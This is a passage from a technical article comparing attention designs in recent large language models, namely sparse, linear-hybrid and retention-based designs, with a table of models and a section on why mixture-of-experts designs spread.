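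Sparse attention also avoids most of the software problems because it keeps an ordinary cache and has no recurrent state. Lai and colleagues say they chose it to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. This supports Scholak's view that tools mattered a great deal, though MiniMax responded by choosing a design that fitted the tools.

However, the cache still grows with the length of the text. For M4, presented in December 2026, MiniMax cut the cache per token to a quarter and moved most of it from the processors' fast memory to solid-state drives. All 68 attention layers are sparse. The layer before each attention layer predicts which blocks of the cache that attention layer will need, so that the server can load them in time. MiniMax says a main reason for the design is the limited supply of fast memory in China. It also says that reinforcement learning and evaluation take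 up 30 to 40 per cent of its research computing, so slow text generation would hold back training too.

MiniMax says M4 on Huawei chips had three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) points out that the comparison involves different models and configurations, so it can't be used to rank the two companies' attention designs.

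DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, but it compresses the cached content as well as selecting from it. This reduces both the size of the cache and the amount the model reads from it, without relying on a recurrent state to store information about the whole text.

### Developers that kept linear layers

Several other developers kept linear attention. In the table, the details for Ling, Kimi and the first two Qwen models come mainly from Raschka, and the rest from developers' reports and press coverage:

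| Model | Total parameters (active, where given) | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 456 billion | 7 lightning : 1 full |
| Ling 2.5 | about 1 trillion | 7 lightning : 1 full |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion (3 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet : 1 full |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion (17 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet : 1 full |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet : 1 sparse |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion (3 billion) | 20 Kimi Delta Attention : 7 full |
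| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention and full |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion (3 billion) | 3 Kimi Delta Attention : 1 full |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion (9.8 billion) | All full |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion) | Sparse in 57 of 60 |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion (66 billion) | All sparse |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Compressed and sparse |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion (23 billion) | 3 sliding-window : 1 full |

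The full-attention layers in Ling and Kimi store a compressed version of the keys and values, but they still attend to every earlier token.

Alibaba's Qwen team has stayed with the three-to-one pattern for more than a year. Qwen3-Next has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 full-attention layers. When the model came out, Nvidia's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture* noted that less mature software cannot switch efficiently between two kinds of attention. Nvidia worked with the developers of SGLang and vLLM so that both could run the model, which helped Alibaba with a problem that MiniMax had given as a reason for avoiding hybrids.

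For Qwen4, Alibaba combined linear with sparse attention. IT之家's *2.4 万亿参数阿里通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* reported in November 2026 that the fourth layer in each group now selects blocks of text too. Unlike MiniMax's version, Qwen4's averages the scoring keys within small blocks before comparing them with the query, which reduces the computation needed for scoring. Hardwareluxx's *Qwen4-Max* notes that Alibaba has not released this model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, connects parts of the new architecture with the shortage of accelerator memory that export controls have caused in China. MiniMax faced the same shortage but chose sparse attention alone, so the shortage does not by itself determine which design a developer chooses.

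Moonshot had evidence for Kimi Linear from a matched experiment before it scaled the design up to K3. An outside team has since compared Moonshot's linear layer, Kimi Delta Attention, with Gated DeltaNet, the one Qwen uses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by roughly two to six points. This is better evidence for choosing Kimi Delta Attention than the success of a finished model, but it does not show how linear attention compares with full attention.

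Ant Group's Ling 2.5 most closely resembles the hybrid that MiniMax abandoned, with the same kind of linear layer in the same ratio. Its developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens. Raschka cautions that this compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of lightning attention. The throughput figure also doesn't measure multi-step reasoning, which was MiniMax's complaint about its own hybrid.

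Most of the other hybrids differ from MiniMax's in two ways that could help with such reasoning. They have full or sparse attention in about a quarter of their layers instead of an eighth, and their linear layers can both adjust what they forget and overwrite old values. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super is in between, with eight attention layers and 40 Mamba-2 layers, which can't overwrite old values.

In 2025 Scholak said that nobody had yet published results for learned hybrids at M2's scale. Kimi K3 and Qwen4-Max both use linear layers and are each more than ten times as large as M2, so size alone evidently doesn't rule out such layers. To find out whether linear layers weaken reasoning, Moonshot or Alibaba would have to train the same model with full attention.

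### What became of retention

None of the models in the table is a pure retention network. Developers of closed models seldom disclose which layer types their models use, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them use retention. The large models most similar to retention networks use lightning attention with a fixed decay rate. Ling 2.5 may be the largest example, if it kept the fixed decay of Ant's earlier Ring-linear models, but an eighth of its layers use full attention.

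Retention's developers at Microsoft later moved away from the original design's two main features, its fixed decay and its lack of a cache. In *You Only Cache Once* (2024), Sun, Dong and colleagues introduced gated retention, whose decay rate depends on the input. They used either gated retention or sliding-window attention in the first half of their YOCO model. The model computes a single set of keys and values from that half's output, and every layer in the second half uses this set. If all the layers of a 32-layer transformer shared one set, its cache would be 32 times smaller.

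Microsoft's small reasoning model Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, released in 2025, uses YOCO's shared cache, but its first half uses Mamba and sliding-window layers rather than retention. This doesn't prove that gated retention was worse than Mamba, because Microsoft's engineers may also have preferred Mamba for its more widely used software.

### Why experts spread further

All 13 models in the table are MoE models. MiniMax has used lightning, full and sparse attention in less than two years but has kept experts throughout. The M2 report contains a controlled test of expert size. In a model with two billion active parameters out of 17.8 billion, trained on 500 billion tokens, MiniMax replaced 32 experts, two of them active, with 128 smaller ones, eight of them active. The score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 19.6 to 24.1, and the score on a programming test rose from 29.7 to 32.5.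 The general knowledge score hardly changed, at 40.2 against 39.8.

Mixture-of-experts layers reduce computation for every token, even in a short chat message, whereas linear attention saves much only on long texts. They also leave the attention mechanism unchanged, so prefix caching and speculative decoding keep working. Their main drawback is the extra memory they need, which a developer can calculate before training. Linear attention may weaken a model's abilities, a loss that MiniMax noticed only after scaling up.

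MoE has also had longer to develop, since Google was training transformers with experts in 2020, three years before the RetNet paper. Early MoE software had serious limitations too, such as fixed capacities and dropped tokens, and linear attention may now be at a similar stage.

Developers have tested MoE independently less often than the number of MoE models suggests, because some borrow from each other's designs. M2, for instance, takes its small experts from DeepSeek's work, and its report cites DeepSeek's bias method for balancing them. Copying a design known to work saves a developer months of experiments, even if another design would have suited its model better.
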